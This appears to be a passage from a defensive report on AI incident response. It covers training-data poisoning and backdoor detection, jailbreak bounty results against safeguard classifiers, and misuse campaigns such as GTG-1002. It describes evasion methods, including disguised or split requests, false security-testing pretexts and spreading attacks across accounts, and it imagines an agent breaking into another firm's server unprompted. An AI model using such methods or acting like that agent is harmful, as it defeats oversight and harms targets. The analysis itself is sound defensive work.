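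Suppose the software company finds the 250 documents in its dataset after training has been scheduled but before it begins. The documents imminently jeopardise the assistant, so the company should declare an incident even though no customer has received bad advice. The definition does not require harm, and the attacker may have planted other documents that staff have not found. If the company's web form had rejected the documents automatically, they would have been only a blocked attempt, comparable to a firewall blocking a connection, which Cichonski and colleagues treat as an ordinary event.

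A safety researcher may send the same prompts as a criminal. If the provider has authorised the test and the researcher stays within its limits, the test is neither a violation nor an incident, although it may reveal a vulnerability. Without authorisation, anything the policy prohibits is still a violation, even if the researcher means well. Good intentions should affect the response, though, and the provider might email the researcher to ask for the results instead of closing the account. Analysts usually cannot tell intentions from a prompt, so they need a list of authorised testers to check.

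A model can also be the attacker. Suppose a company tests an AI agent on a programming task and the agent breaks into another firm's server without being told to. The firm that owns the server has an ordinary intrusion. The company running the agent has an incident too, because the statute does not limit the jeopardy test to an organisation's own systems. The statute covers an "occurrence" and does not mention an attacker or intention, so nobody has to decide whether the agent meant to break in.

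The company may first hear about the break-in from the other firm. Nelson and colleagues advise organisations to take outside reports seriously, such as another party's claim that the organisation's system is attacking theirs. The agent may have acted without anyone compromising it, so this counts as a model-level compromise only if an investigation finds that an adversary caused the behaviour, perhaps through a backdoor.

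### Deciding when to declare

A large provider could not treat every prompt that violates an acceptable-use policy as an incident, even though a literal reading would require it. If its safeguard classifier flagged 10,000 prompts a day and an analyst spent five minutes on each, the reviews would take more than 800 hours a day. Most reviews would find nothing that needed action, and the team would have less time for serious cases.

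The volume is a good reason to avoid opening a separate case for every jailbreak, but not to ignore jailbreaks. Nelson and colleagues expect organisations to use software to reduce large sets of events to a number people can examine. A provider can record each flagged prompt automatically, apply a standard response such as a warning, and send only selected prompts or groups of prompts to an analyst. A federal agency has less freedom because it cannot exclude violations that the statute covers. It could still record many minor violations under one incident, since the statutory definition does not require a separate case for each.

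A broad definition may suit a smaller team. A US government team's *Incident Response Guide* adopts the 2012 definition, which it describes as "deliberately broad", and says the process starts when someone becomes aware of a potential incident. That is manageable when staff report a few problems a week, but much less so when a classifier produces thousands of flags a day.

Counting no jailbreaks as incidents would hide the campaign in the jailbreak case, though some providers might prefer this on the grounds that a refusal means the safeguard worked and a success is a matter of model quality. Suppose the eleven accounts sent 44 flagged prompts over the ten days, or four each. No single account would look unusual, and a provider that deleted refused prompts would have little left to compare across accounts. The provider therefore needs to keep failed attempts for a while, even though it will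 never investigate most of them.

The following criteria are an interpretation of how the federal definition applies to each situation. An organisation would adjust them to its own traffic and staff.

| Situation | Declare an incident when | Until then |
|---|---|---|
| Suspicious training documents | Documents that appear planted have entered a dataset | Log the documents that filters reject |
| Harmful model behaviour | Staff can reproduce it or several users report it, and the obvious innocent causes do not explain it | Treat it as an adverse event and look for similar reports |
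| One jailbreak | The output could cause serious harm or reveals confidential information | Record the violation and apply the standard response |
| Related jailbreak attempts | Shared wording, timing or account details link them, even if the model refused them all | Keep the flagged prompts for comparison |
| Published jailbreak technique | It appears in users' prompts, or there is specific evidence that someone is about to use it | Test it and record any vulnerability |
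| Changed system prompt or weights | The live version differs from the approved one | Keep a record of approved versions |
| Model acting against outside systems | Logs or a credible outside report indicate access that nobody authorised | Check the model's activity against its permitted tasks |

Nelson and colleagues also tell staff to consider known false positives before declaring an incident. For a model provider, these would include its own safety tests, which send hostile prompts after every update and could look just like a campaign. Meeting the criteria does not determine an incident's severity. It also does not oblige the organisation to notify a regulator, because reporting laws set their own thresholds.

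CoSAI suggests that an AI or machine learning engineer declare an incident and that the incident commander be accountable for the decision. But anyone should be able to report a concern. 18F told its staff to "report early and report often" and promised that nobody would get into trouble for contacting the response team. A support agent at the software company could follow that advice without knowing what data poisoning is.

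The model provider can declare an incident as soon as its analyst has linked the eleven accounts and checked them against the list of authorised testers. It does not need to know whether one person controls all of them, because strangers who copied the same prompt would still be violating its policy. The software company cannot declare an incident yet, because one screenshot of bad advice does not meet the criteria. Its staff must first try to reproduce the answer and search for similar complaints.

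## Detecting manipulated training data

Before any customer complained, staff at the software company in the dataset case could have noticed the 250 planted documents while collecting text, preparing the dataset, training the model or testing it. The evidence differs at each stage, so a check at one can catch an attack missed at another.

### How few documents an attacker needs

Earlier research on poisoning a model's original training data assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed percentage of it, which for a large model would be an impractical amount of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The largest trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words). The team hid 100, 250 or 500 poisoned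 documents in the training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger and then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

The attack worked on models of every size with 250 poisoned documents but failed with 100. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attacker needed about the same number of documents as the dataset grew, so the poisoned share shrank.

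Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned an existing model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which is closer to what the software company did. Here the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests. The team varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and again the attack's success depended much more on the number of poisoned examples than on their share of the data. Without the trigger, the poisoned models kept refusing harmful requests and did about as well on standard benchmarks as models fine-tuned on clean data.

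In the dataset case, 250 documents could plausibly be enough, but that is not a universal minimum. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours, and a subtler one might need more documents. They did not test whether a backdoor from original training survives the safety training that normally follows, though in one experiment further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

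### Provenance records and file hashes

A provenance record states where a document came from, when the company collected it and, if possible, who wrote it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing a single letter in the file produces a different hash, so staff can find altered files by recording the hashes at collection and comparing them with hashes computed again before training.

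Comparing documents with their recorded hashes exposes tampering by an intruder who breaks into the data store. An altered document no longer matches its recorded hash, and an added document has none. Hashes can also help when a company downloads web pages from a list that someone else compiled. If an attacker has bought a listed domain since then, the new page will not match the hash that the compiler recorded. But honest website owners change their pages too, so many mismatches will be innocent.

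Comparing hashes shows whether a file has changed since someone recorded its hash, but not whether the file was clean when the company collected it. In the dataset case, the company stored exactly what the attacker wrote, so every hash would match.

Provenance records are more useful here, because they can expose a burst of submissions from one account. CoSAI recommends tracking which user inputs enter future training data. A patient attacker could submit five documents from each of 50 accounts and forum names, and none of them would look unusual. The records would still help later, since staff who suspected the web form could set aside everything that came through it.

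### Screening the documents

Statistical screening looks for documents that differ from the rest. A perplexity filter measures how improbable a text is according to a language model, so it is good at catching inserted nonsense and would probably flag the gibberish that Souly and colleagues used. Activation clustering runs each document through a model, records the model's internal numbers (its activations) and checks whether a small group of documents forms a separate cluster.

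Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, object that such methods need the poisoned training set, which an auditor given only the finished model does not have. The software company has the training set, but the planted documents are fluent support advice about real software, so they may not differ much from the other 99,750 documents.

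Low base rates make screening expensive even when the detector is good. Suppose an attacker has planted 250 documents in a dataset of 100 million, and staff read 100,000 documents at random. Each planted document has a one in a thousand chance of being in the sample. The probability that the sample contains at least one is therefore

$$1 - (1 - 0.001)^{250} \approx 0.22$$

At five minutes per document, the review would take staff more than 8,000 hours, with a 78% chance that it would include no planted documents. A detector that flags 0.1% of the documents would also give them 100,000 to read. If those include all 250 planted documents, staff would find about a thousand times as many on average for the same amount of reading, but 399 of every 400 flagged documents would still be false positives.

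The software company's position is much better, because the same 250 documents are a far larger share of a small dataset.

| | A dataset of 100 million documents | The software company's 100,000 documents |
|---|---|---|
| Planted share of all documents | 0.00025% | 0.25% |
| Chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains a planted document | 0.25% | 92% |
| Documents to read if a detector flags 1% | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
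| Planted share of flagged documents, if the detector catches all 250 | 1 in 4,000 | 1 in 4 |

An employee is less likely to detect the attack than the 92% chance of sampling a planted document suggests. One planted document looks like a forum post with bad advice, which is common. To notice the unusual phrase, the employee needs at least two planted documents, and a sample of 1,000 contains that many about 71% of the time. The employee must also connect the two posts, which may be hundreds of pages apart.

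### CoSAI's playbook for poisoned data

The sample playbook in CoSAI's framework has two steps, apart from preset values for priority and severity. First, a program scans the dataset for distribution shift (a change in the overall make-up of the data) or label anomalies (examples whose category does not fit their content). A data point counts as anomalous if its score exceeds 0.85. A person then reviews the scores, compares the results with known poisoning patterns and decides how likely poisoning is.

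CoSAI does not define the score, and the number of documents flagged depends on the definition. If 0.85 is a percentile rank, the program flags the most unusual 15% of the documents, and the software company has 15,000 documents to read, which takes about 1,250 hours. If it is a probability from a classifier trained on earlier attacks, the program might flag nothing.

Neither scan fits the dataset case well. A check for distribution shift needs an earlier dataset for comparison, and this may be the company's first. Even if there is an earlier one, 250 documents would change the mix by only a quarter of one percent. The documents also have no category labels, because they consist of questions and advice. A program could treat the advice as the label and test whether it suits the question. This is probably the playbook's best way to find the manipulated documents, since a reply about a security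 setting looks odd under a question about invoices. But forum discussions often go off topic, so the test would also flag many honest posts.

As written, the playbook would probably miss the planted documents. A search for repeated phrases would be a better scan for its first step. A program could list every sequence of up to six words, count how many documents contain it and compare that with how often it appears in ordinary accounting text. A phrase that appears in 250 documents from apparently unrelated people, and almost nowhere else, would rank near the top. So would product names, menu labels and error messages, but staff could read a list of phrases much faster than the documents themselves.

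Attackers can avoid repeating a phrase, so a phrase count would be of little use against some backdoors. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built backdoors whose poisoned examples referred to Joe Biden by various titles and nicknames. The trigger was the plain name "Joe Biden", which never appeared in the training data. Another of their backdoors responded to a style of slang.

CoSAI's workflow also ends when the reviewer finishes. The framework's playbook for prompt injection includes further steps to alert the security operations centre and log the incident, and a company that adopts the poisoning playbook should add them.

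### Watching the model train

During training, engineers track the model's average prediction error and periodically test the model on examples it has not seen. These measurements reveal crude poisoning, such as a large block of corrupted files that raises the error or lowers accuracy.

Errors recorded during training are unlikely to reveal 250 fluent planted documents. Training software usually processes documents in batches. With batches of 32, the size Souly and colleagues used for fine-tuning, only about one batch in thirteen in the dataset case would contain a planted document, and its error would be averaged with the errors of 31 ordinary ones. Periodic tests would not help much either. Souly and colleagues could watch their backdoors form because they knew the trigger and added it to the test prompts. The software company cannot do this because it does not know the trigger.

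Recording the prediction error for each document separately might help. After training on 200 planted documents, a model should predict the next one with unusually low error. Duplicated posts and standard email templates also produce low error, so this would give staff another list of documents to check. Saving copies of the weights at intervals is also worthwhile. The copies only become useful once someone knows the trigger, when the team can test each one to see when the behaviour appeared.

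### Testing the finished model

Standard benchmarks use a fixed set of questions, so they can reveal only errors that affect the answers to those questions. Alber and colleagues showed the consequences for medicine in a January 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. According to TechSpot, they used The Pile, a well-known training dataset, and chose 60 topics from general medicine, neurosurgery and medications. They used GPT-3.5 to write convincing medical misinformation, substituted it for some of the genuine text and trained models on the result. They then reduced the amount of misinformation to find out how little would still have an effect.

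When misinformation made up 0.001% of the training data, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information. Poisoning did not cause all of these errors, since a clean model also makes medical mistakes. However, NYU Langone, the hospital system where the researchers work, reports a significantly greater risk of medical harm at this level of poisoning. The poisoned models performed about as well as the clean ones on five medical benchmarks.

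Because this attack had no trigger, anyone who asked about an affected subject could receive a false answer, yet the benchmarks did not detect it. A backdoor is even harder to detect with benchmarks because it changes the model's behaviour only when the input contains the trigger.

### Scanning the finished model for backdoors

Backdoor scanners try to find the hidden behaviour without knowing the trigger. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes one that exploits memorisation. Models memorise some of their training text, and a backdoored model tends to memorise the poisoned examples especially strongly. The scanner prompts the model with formatting markers from its chat template, which can make it reproduce fragments of those examples, then searches them for possible triggers.

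The scanner scores each candidate trigger by how the model responds to it. A real trigger tends to draw the model's attention almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much less random, because the model switches to the answer the attacker chose. Parts of the trigger often work too, so the scanner does not have to recover the exact phrase. It returns a ranked list of candidates for someone to check.

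Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner detected 36 of 41 backdoored models whose trigger produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms.

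Microsoft says its scanner needs the model's files, so it cannot examine a model that a company reaches only through another provider's service. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response and may miss other kinds of backdoor, so Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence. It also depends on memorisation, and when Haselhorst and colleagues looked for memorised examples in their own backdoored model, only one of 512 unprompted outputs contained any hint of the backdoor.

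If the company has its model's files, this scanner suits the dataset case fairly well, because the trigger is a phrase and the bad advice is probably much the same each time. A scan before release would have been worth running, though a clean result would not have ruled out an attack.

A simpler approach is to try many possible triggers. Hughes and colleagues released about 800 backdoored models for testing detection methods, the largest with 70 billion parameters. They inserted each of roughly 24,000 candidates into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the unwanted behaviour followed. This found the trigger in every model whose backdoor worked, while searches that used the model's gradients kept finding ordinary jailbreaks.

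However, the candidates always included the real trigger, which a defender could not guarantee. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts takes 3.6 million responses. Those tokens form 576 million ordered pairs, and the phrase in the dataset case may be longer than two tokens. The method also requires the defender to know what behaviour to look for. Before the screenshot arrived, the software company had no reason to test for advice about that setting.

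Staff can search for the planted output instead of the trigger, and the screenshot should make this easier because it shows an example of that output. BAIT, the method that won both language-model rounds of a US government research programme on hidden triggers, searches this way, according to the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026). The report also covers composite backdoors, which need one phrase in the system prompt and another in the user's message, so anyone who tested a model without its usual system prompt would miss them.

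### Comparing the model with a clean one

The software company can also use the original model from before fine-tuning. Haselhorst and colleagues take a suspect model and a clean reference model, and train the reference on around 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations closely match the suspect's. Since those prompts are very unlikely to contain the trigger, the reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour without learning the backdoor. They then give both models a broad set of new prompts and look at where the activations still differ.

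This method can point to the right subject even if none of the prompts contains the exact trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues tested it on a model that quoted Voldemort when a user expressed obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter. It scored 0.78, against 0.18 for a random order, on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking of the relevant prompts. For a backdoor that responded to one literal string, it scored 0.40, against 0.17 for a random order. The dataset case is more like the literal string, because few other phrases are close in meaning to an unusual phrase. Trigger examples also made up about 5% of the training data for the backdoors the researchers made themselves, compared with 0.25% in the dataset case.

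*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) also compares a fine-tuned model with its original, but looks for poisoning that affects a whole task, such as writing verse, without a trigger phrase. The program first finds the tasks on which the two models' predictions differ most. It then looks for words or phrases that recur in the fine-tuned model's answers and never appear in the original's, and raises an alarm if one appears in at least 60% of the answers to a task. The paper evaluates the method on 216 poisoned models.

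It would probably miss the dataset case, because the bad advice appears only after the phrase and so would almost never reach 60% of the answers on any task. Trigger scanners miss attacks that work without a trigger phrase. Sun and colleagues ran a published trigger scanner on 18 of their poisoned models, and it flagged none of them. A company therefore needs both kinds of scan to cover both kinds of attack.

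### Whether a backdoor can be undetectable

A better scanner may close some of these gaps, but mathematics limits what any scanner can do. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) considered a company that hires a malicious outside firm to train a classifier.

One of their proofs uses digital signatures, the technique that lets a computer confirm that a software update is genuine. The malicious firm adds a hidden signature check to the model. If an input carries a valid signature, the model gives the answer the firm wants. Otherwise, it behaves like the original model. Only someone with the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a client who can send inputs to the model but cannot inspect it has no practical way to find an input that exposes the backdoor.

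Another proof covers a client who can inspect everything, including the weights and the training data, but it applies only to certain methods that learn from randomly chosen features. With these methods, the firm can use the prescribed algorithm and data, because it needs to tamper only with the random numbers. Both proofs rest on standard cryptographic assumptions, for example that nobody can forge a signature in a reasonable amount of time.

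Neither result describes the dataset case, where the attacker supplied some documents and the software company ran the training with its own code and random numbers. The proofs matter more for the base model, because its developer controlled the whole process and the company has to trust it. The proofs also concern classifiers rather than models that write text.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) concludes that an attacker who can only supply data cannot teach a model a backdoor rule that is too hard for a defender to learn. The attacker has to use labelled examples to teach the model which inputs should set off the backdoor, and a defender with the same number of labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule. If the attacker's backdoor misses at most 5% of triggers and fires on at most 5% of other inputs, the defender's copy will also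 be wrong at most 5% of the time.

Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The attack and the defender's reconstruction of the secret rule both succeeded when the rule was easy, but did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard. The proof does not cover attackers who optimise the planted inputs. It applies to working out the trigger rule, not to noticing that a backdoor exists, and it assumes that the defender has many examples of inputs that activate the backdoor. The software company has only one such input and has not yet recognised it as a trigger.

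### Noticing bad output in use

After launch, the company can monitor what the assistant writes. CoSAI recommends measuring drift in a model's inputs and outputs, and lists poisoning among the threats this may reveal. That is reasonable for poisoning that affects many answers. But if the assistant answers 2,000 questions a day and three customers use the phrase in seven weeks, the three bad answers among 98,000 will not noticeably change any average.

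Checking each answer against a trusted source works better, because the checker does not need to know the trigger. Alber and colleagues compared the medical claims in their models' answers with a database of established medical relationships. NYU Langone reports that this caught 91.9% of the malicious content in a simulation. That figure does not include false alarms, which can far outnumber real ones when bad answers are rare. If a similar checker at the software company wrongly flagged 1% of good answers, it would produce about 980 false alarms in seven weeks and at most three real ones.

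The company could use a narrower rule and hold back any answer that tells a customer to switch off a security setting, unless the manual gives the same advice. Such answers should be uncommon, so an employee could read them all. Somebody who knew nothing about data poisoning could have written this rule, and it would have caught the first bad answer. It would not catch harmful advice that nobody had thought to list.

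### Compared with an ordinary intrusion

Security teams already deal with rare attacks and frequent false alarms on ordinary networks. Finding 250 poisoned documents among 100,000 is not obviously harder than noticing the intruder who controlled a database server for six weeks.

A poisoned document is harder to describe in advance than a suspicious address or malicious code. A watchlist can include an address that attackers have used before, and malware scanners can recognise malicious code, even inside a model's files. Microsoft treats such code as a well-understood risk and poisoning as a subtler one. A planted forum post contains no code and may not resemble anything used in an earlier attack. Poisoning also takes longer to confirm than the password theft, because the software company cannot telephone an anonymous forum user and rely on the answer.

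However, the attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents before the company trains on them, and cannot alter the company's copies afterwards without breaking in. Souly and colleagues similarly argue that publicity about these attacks helps defenders more than attackers. If the company keeps the dataset, it can scan it again whenever a better method appears and compare it with earlier versions to see what was added, whereas it cannot go back and examine network traffic that nobody recorded. Once a support agent has spotted a phrase that several complaints share, an ordinary text search will take only minutes to find every document that contains it.

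## Detecting a jailbreak campaign

The model provider in the jailbreak case would learn very little from its network monitoring tools, which record only valid logins, normal requests and successful replies. The logs would look the same if the eleven account holders had asked harmless questions. Even a refusal is logged as a successful reply, because the server has returned text without an error. The evidence is in the meaning of the prompts and replies, so the provider needs tools that analyse their content.

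### Classifiers for prompts and answers

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published test results for two generations of safeguard classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first. The team wrote a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted content, such as explanations of high-school chemistry, and prohibited content, such as help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then generated examples of both kinds, which the team varied by translating them, paraphrasing them and applying known jailbreak techniques.

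They used these examples to train an input classifier, which reads the prompt, and an output classifier, which reads the answer as the model writes it. After every token, the output classifier estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer partway through.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most of the prohibited questions in a subject. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In more than 3,000 estimated hours, nobody got answers to all ten with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. The team traced one apparent success to a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer. The prototype also refused far too many harmless requests to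 be practical for everyday use.

Sharma and colleagues then trained a more practical version. In automated tests using jailbreaks held back from training, the protected model refused over 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without classifiers. Refusals on real traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, and running the model took 23.7% more computing power. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that a bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses) produced one universal jailbreak against the first generation.

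### Reading the answer together with the question

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two general ways around the first generation of constitutional classifiers. Some attackers scattered pieces of a prohibited request through a long, harmless text, so the input classifier did not detect it. Others got the model to answer in code words. The output classifier checked the answer without the prompt that explained the code, so the answer appeared to be about something harmless.

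Disguises like these can make the model's answers worse. On difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. The gap worried the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find disguises that reduce accuracy less.

The second generation uses an exchange classifier, which reads the answer in the context of the prompt. This made the code words easier to recognise but raised the cost of the safeguards by half. To reduce the cost, Cunningham and colleagues had a cheap first stage check all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a more expensive classifier. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to the activations that the protected model already produces as it writes:

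$$p_t = \sigma(w \cdot a_t + b)$$

Here $a_t$ stands for the activations at token $t$, training sets $w$ and $b$, and $\sigma$ turns the result into a score between 0 and 1. The system averages the scores of neighbouring tokens, so one odd word is unlikely to trigger it. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, the researchers estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the system also scores the exchange with a separate classifier and combines the two results.

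The team again paid people to attack each version, this time with eight target questions. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Real traffic refused | Computing cost relative to the first system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
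| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Two-stage version | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Final version with probe | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

The reduction in cost is the clearest result. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in about 993,000 attempts, less than half the rate of the older design, although the bounty rules and questions changed between rounds. The results do not show that the final version is more robust than the two-stage one. At the two-stage version's rate, the final version's 198,000 attempts would have produced about 1.7 vulnerabilities, so finding only one could easily be luck. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, using automated tools and substantial effort.

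Cunningham and colleagues compare the final version's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% from 2025, but their own rebuilt version of the older design had a rate of only 0.073%, so the fall in refusals is smaller than their comparison suggests.

All these figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own product. The UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the research organisation FAR.AI also attacked versions of the system, but the table's comparison is based on Anthropic's bounty programme. OpenAI also uses a two-tier filter, but its first tier checks whether a conversation concerns biology, while Anthropic's looks for jailbreak attempts. Cunningham and colleagues do not compare the two systems' results. None of these tests measures the share of real attackers that a classifier catches, because a provider cannot count attacks it doesn't notice.

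### Why most alerts are false

Blocking prohibited answers is a different job from finding the people who ask for them. Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 95% of the malicious ones and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Each day it produces

$$100 \times 0.95 = 95$$

true alerts and

$$9{,}999{,}900 \times 0.001 \approx 10{,}000$$

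false ones. Fewer than one alert in a hundred is real, and reading them all would again take analysts more than 800 hours a day.

This classifier works well as a filter. It stops almost all malicious conversations and wrongly interrupts only one honest conversation in a thousand, and nobody has to review its decisions before they take effect. However, it is close to useless on its own as a source of leads for an incident response team, because halving the false alarms would still leave 5,000 a day. The provider could raise the threshold until analysts could read every alert, but the classifier would then miss more attacks.

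### Counting flags by account

An analyst can get much more out of the same alerts by grouping them by account. Suppose the 10 million conversations come from 500,000 accounts, with 20 conversations each, and the provider investigates any account with at least three flags in a day. If the classifier's errors are independent, meaning that one false flag does not make another more likely on the same account, the expected number of innocent accounts that reach three flags is

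$$500{,}000 \times \binom{20}{3} \times 0.001^3 \approx 0.6$$

The middle term counts the 1,140 ways to choose three conversations out of 20. The rule therefore wrongly selects about one account every two days.

If five accounts hold all 100 malicious conversations, with 20 each, the classifier flags an average of 19 per account, and the chance of missing any of the five accounts is negligible. The provider's false alerts fall from 10,000 to fewer than one with the same classifier.

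An attacker can defeat the rule by using more accounts. The table assumes that each account still has 20 conversations a day, and that any not used for the attack are ordinary.

| Accounts used by the attacker | Malicious conversations per account | Attacker's accounts selected per day, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 5 |
| 25 | 4 | 24.7 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.8 |
| 100 | 1 | 0.02 |

An attacker who uses 25 accounts loses nearly all of them, but if the attacker uses 100, the provider would select only about one every two months. Even then, it would select that account only because two false flags happened to fall on the same account as a true one.

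The evidence may also be spread over several days. If each of the eleven accounts in the jailbreak case produces four flagged conversations over ten days, the daily rule will probably select none of them. A rule of four flags in ten days would select all eleven. Under the same assumptions, it would also select about 28 innocent accounts, few enough for an analyst to check.

The weak point in these calculations is the assumption that errors are independent. A novelist writing a thriller about a poisoner, or a security researcher who studies malicious code, may set off the classifier every day for a month. Suppose 1,000 of the 500,000 accounts belong to people like this and the classifier wrongly flags a fifth of their conversations, producing 4,000 false flags a day. If the other accounts produce the remaining 6,000, the overall error rate is still 0.1%. But about 800 of these 1,000 honest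 users will reach three flags in a day, and the five real attackers will be mixed in with them.

There is some evidence that errors cluster. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so a chemist would have more false flags than most people. They also compared how the classifiers ranked the same jailbreak attempts. The two separate classifiers' rankings were more alike than those of the larger one and the probe, so a second check by a similar classifier adds less than a calculation that assumes independent errors would suggest.

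The provider can reduce this problem by learning who its unusual users are. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes an Anthropic verification programme that lets defensive security practitioners continue work its safeguards might otherwise block. An analyst can also compare an account's activity with its own history. The novelist's flags arrive steadily and concern the same plot, while an attacker is more likely to disguise one request in many different ways.

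### Linking accounts to each other

When an attacker spreads the work over 100 accounts, the provider has to find what the accounts have in common. Shared wording is one link, as in the jailbreak case. Others include a shared registration date, payment card or proxy (a relay that hides where traffic comes from). Network records are useful here because they can link accounts, even though they don't contain users' requests.

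Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows the scale of several illicit distillation campaigns, in which one company secretly collects another's model outputs to train its own model. Some operators manipulated prompts to get around safeguards, though these are not jailbreak campaigns in the usual sense. Anthropic attributes the largest to Alibaba and says it peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned one pool of accounts, the traffic moved to another. Anthropic now tries to trace proxy accounts to an organisation so that it can act against them together.

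In another of these campaigns, the operator first sent more than 12,000 requests, each testing a different technique for extracting Claude's reasoning. Most failed, and the operator used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. A provider that groups failed attempts may notice this kind of testing before the main attack.

Links between accounts can also mislead. Some accounts in the Alibaba pool carried requests from two other companies, because different customers used the same proxy services. Another single account was a reseller's relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. An analyst who treats every shared address as proof of a single attacker will sometimes merge several groups into one, or blame a reseller's customers for each other's prompts.

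### The GTG-1002 campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude to break into organisations' computers. Anthropic named the group GTG-1002 and attributed it to the Chinese state. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, with a handful of confirmed intrusions.

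Claude's training should have made it refuse this work. The operators got around this training by claiming to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and presenting the attacks as defensive tests. Their software also divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning a server or checking whether a password worked. On its own, each task looked like the legitimate requests security professionals make every day. Anthropic estimates that Claude carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work, with people making the main decisions.

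Anthropic says that "the sustained nature of the attack" eventually triggered detection. At the attack's peak, the group sent thousands of requests, at several per second, which is faster than a person could type. During the ten-day investigation, staff banned accounts as they found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities while still establishing the extent of the operation. Anthropic published its account in November and said it had improved its cyber classifiers and begun work on detecting autonomous attacks earlier.

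Guru and colleagues later compared GTG-1002 with other accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, 832 accounts in all, using MITRE's standard catalogue of attack techniques. GTG-1002 used 30 techniques, compared with a median of 16, but several low-risk actors used more than 30, so a count of techniques would not have singled it out. The group stood out because its software let Claude carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. Anthropic is now developing signals for that pattern, such as long sequences of actions without human input. The 832 accounts are cases that Anthropic found and could describe in detail, so they don't show how many it missed.

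Outside security specialists criticised how little Anthropic disclosed. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* quotes a consultant who complained that there were no indicators of compromise. These are technical traces, such as server addresses, that other defenders could search for. SC Media noted that Anthropic had not explained how it attributed the attack to China, and that no government agency had by then publicly corroborated the attribution.

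These are reasonable complaints. An organisation that suspected it was one of the 30 targets could not check its own logs against anything Anthropic published. Anthropic also did not disclose how many accounts the group used or how long it was active before detection, so outsiders cannot judge how quickly the monitoring worked. Readers have to rely on one company's description of events on its own service, although the missing details do not show that the attack was exaggerated. Anthropic's September 2026 account is better in this respect because it lists domains and network addresses for some cases.

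### Campaigns disclosed in 2026

Several of the newer cases use the same method of dividing work into harmless-looking parts. Anthropic describes a group in Yemen that used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles. The group hid the software's purpose and split the work across sessions, so no single conversation revealed it. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many but not all of the requests. An exchange classifier shares the older design's limitation here, because it reads one conversation at a time.

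A group in Russia that was developing software for attack drones had nine accounts, and eight of them did only ordinary freelance work. In a case like this, grouping accounts helps only if the analyst already has a reason to suspect one of them.

In May 2026, Anthropic's biological safety classifier blocked a user's request for help with a grant application for research to make a virus spread more easily and evade immunity. The classifier had blocked every related exchange, but staff still investigated because of the subject and a link to a military institute. They found a platform that served dozens of life-science researchers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude. They would have missed it if they had not investigated further after the block. Anthropic does not claim that these researchers intended harm.

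The same case shows how persistent such a campaign can be. Anthropic banned the associated accounts, but the operator regained access within days. The platform's developers changed it to send biology questions to other companies' more permissive models, and wrote an automatic test that failed if a question Claude would normally refuse still reached Claude.

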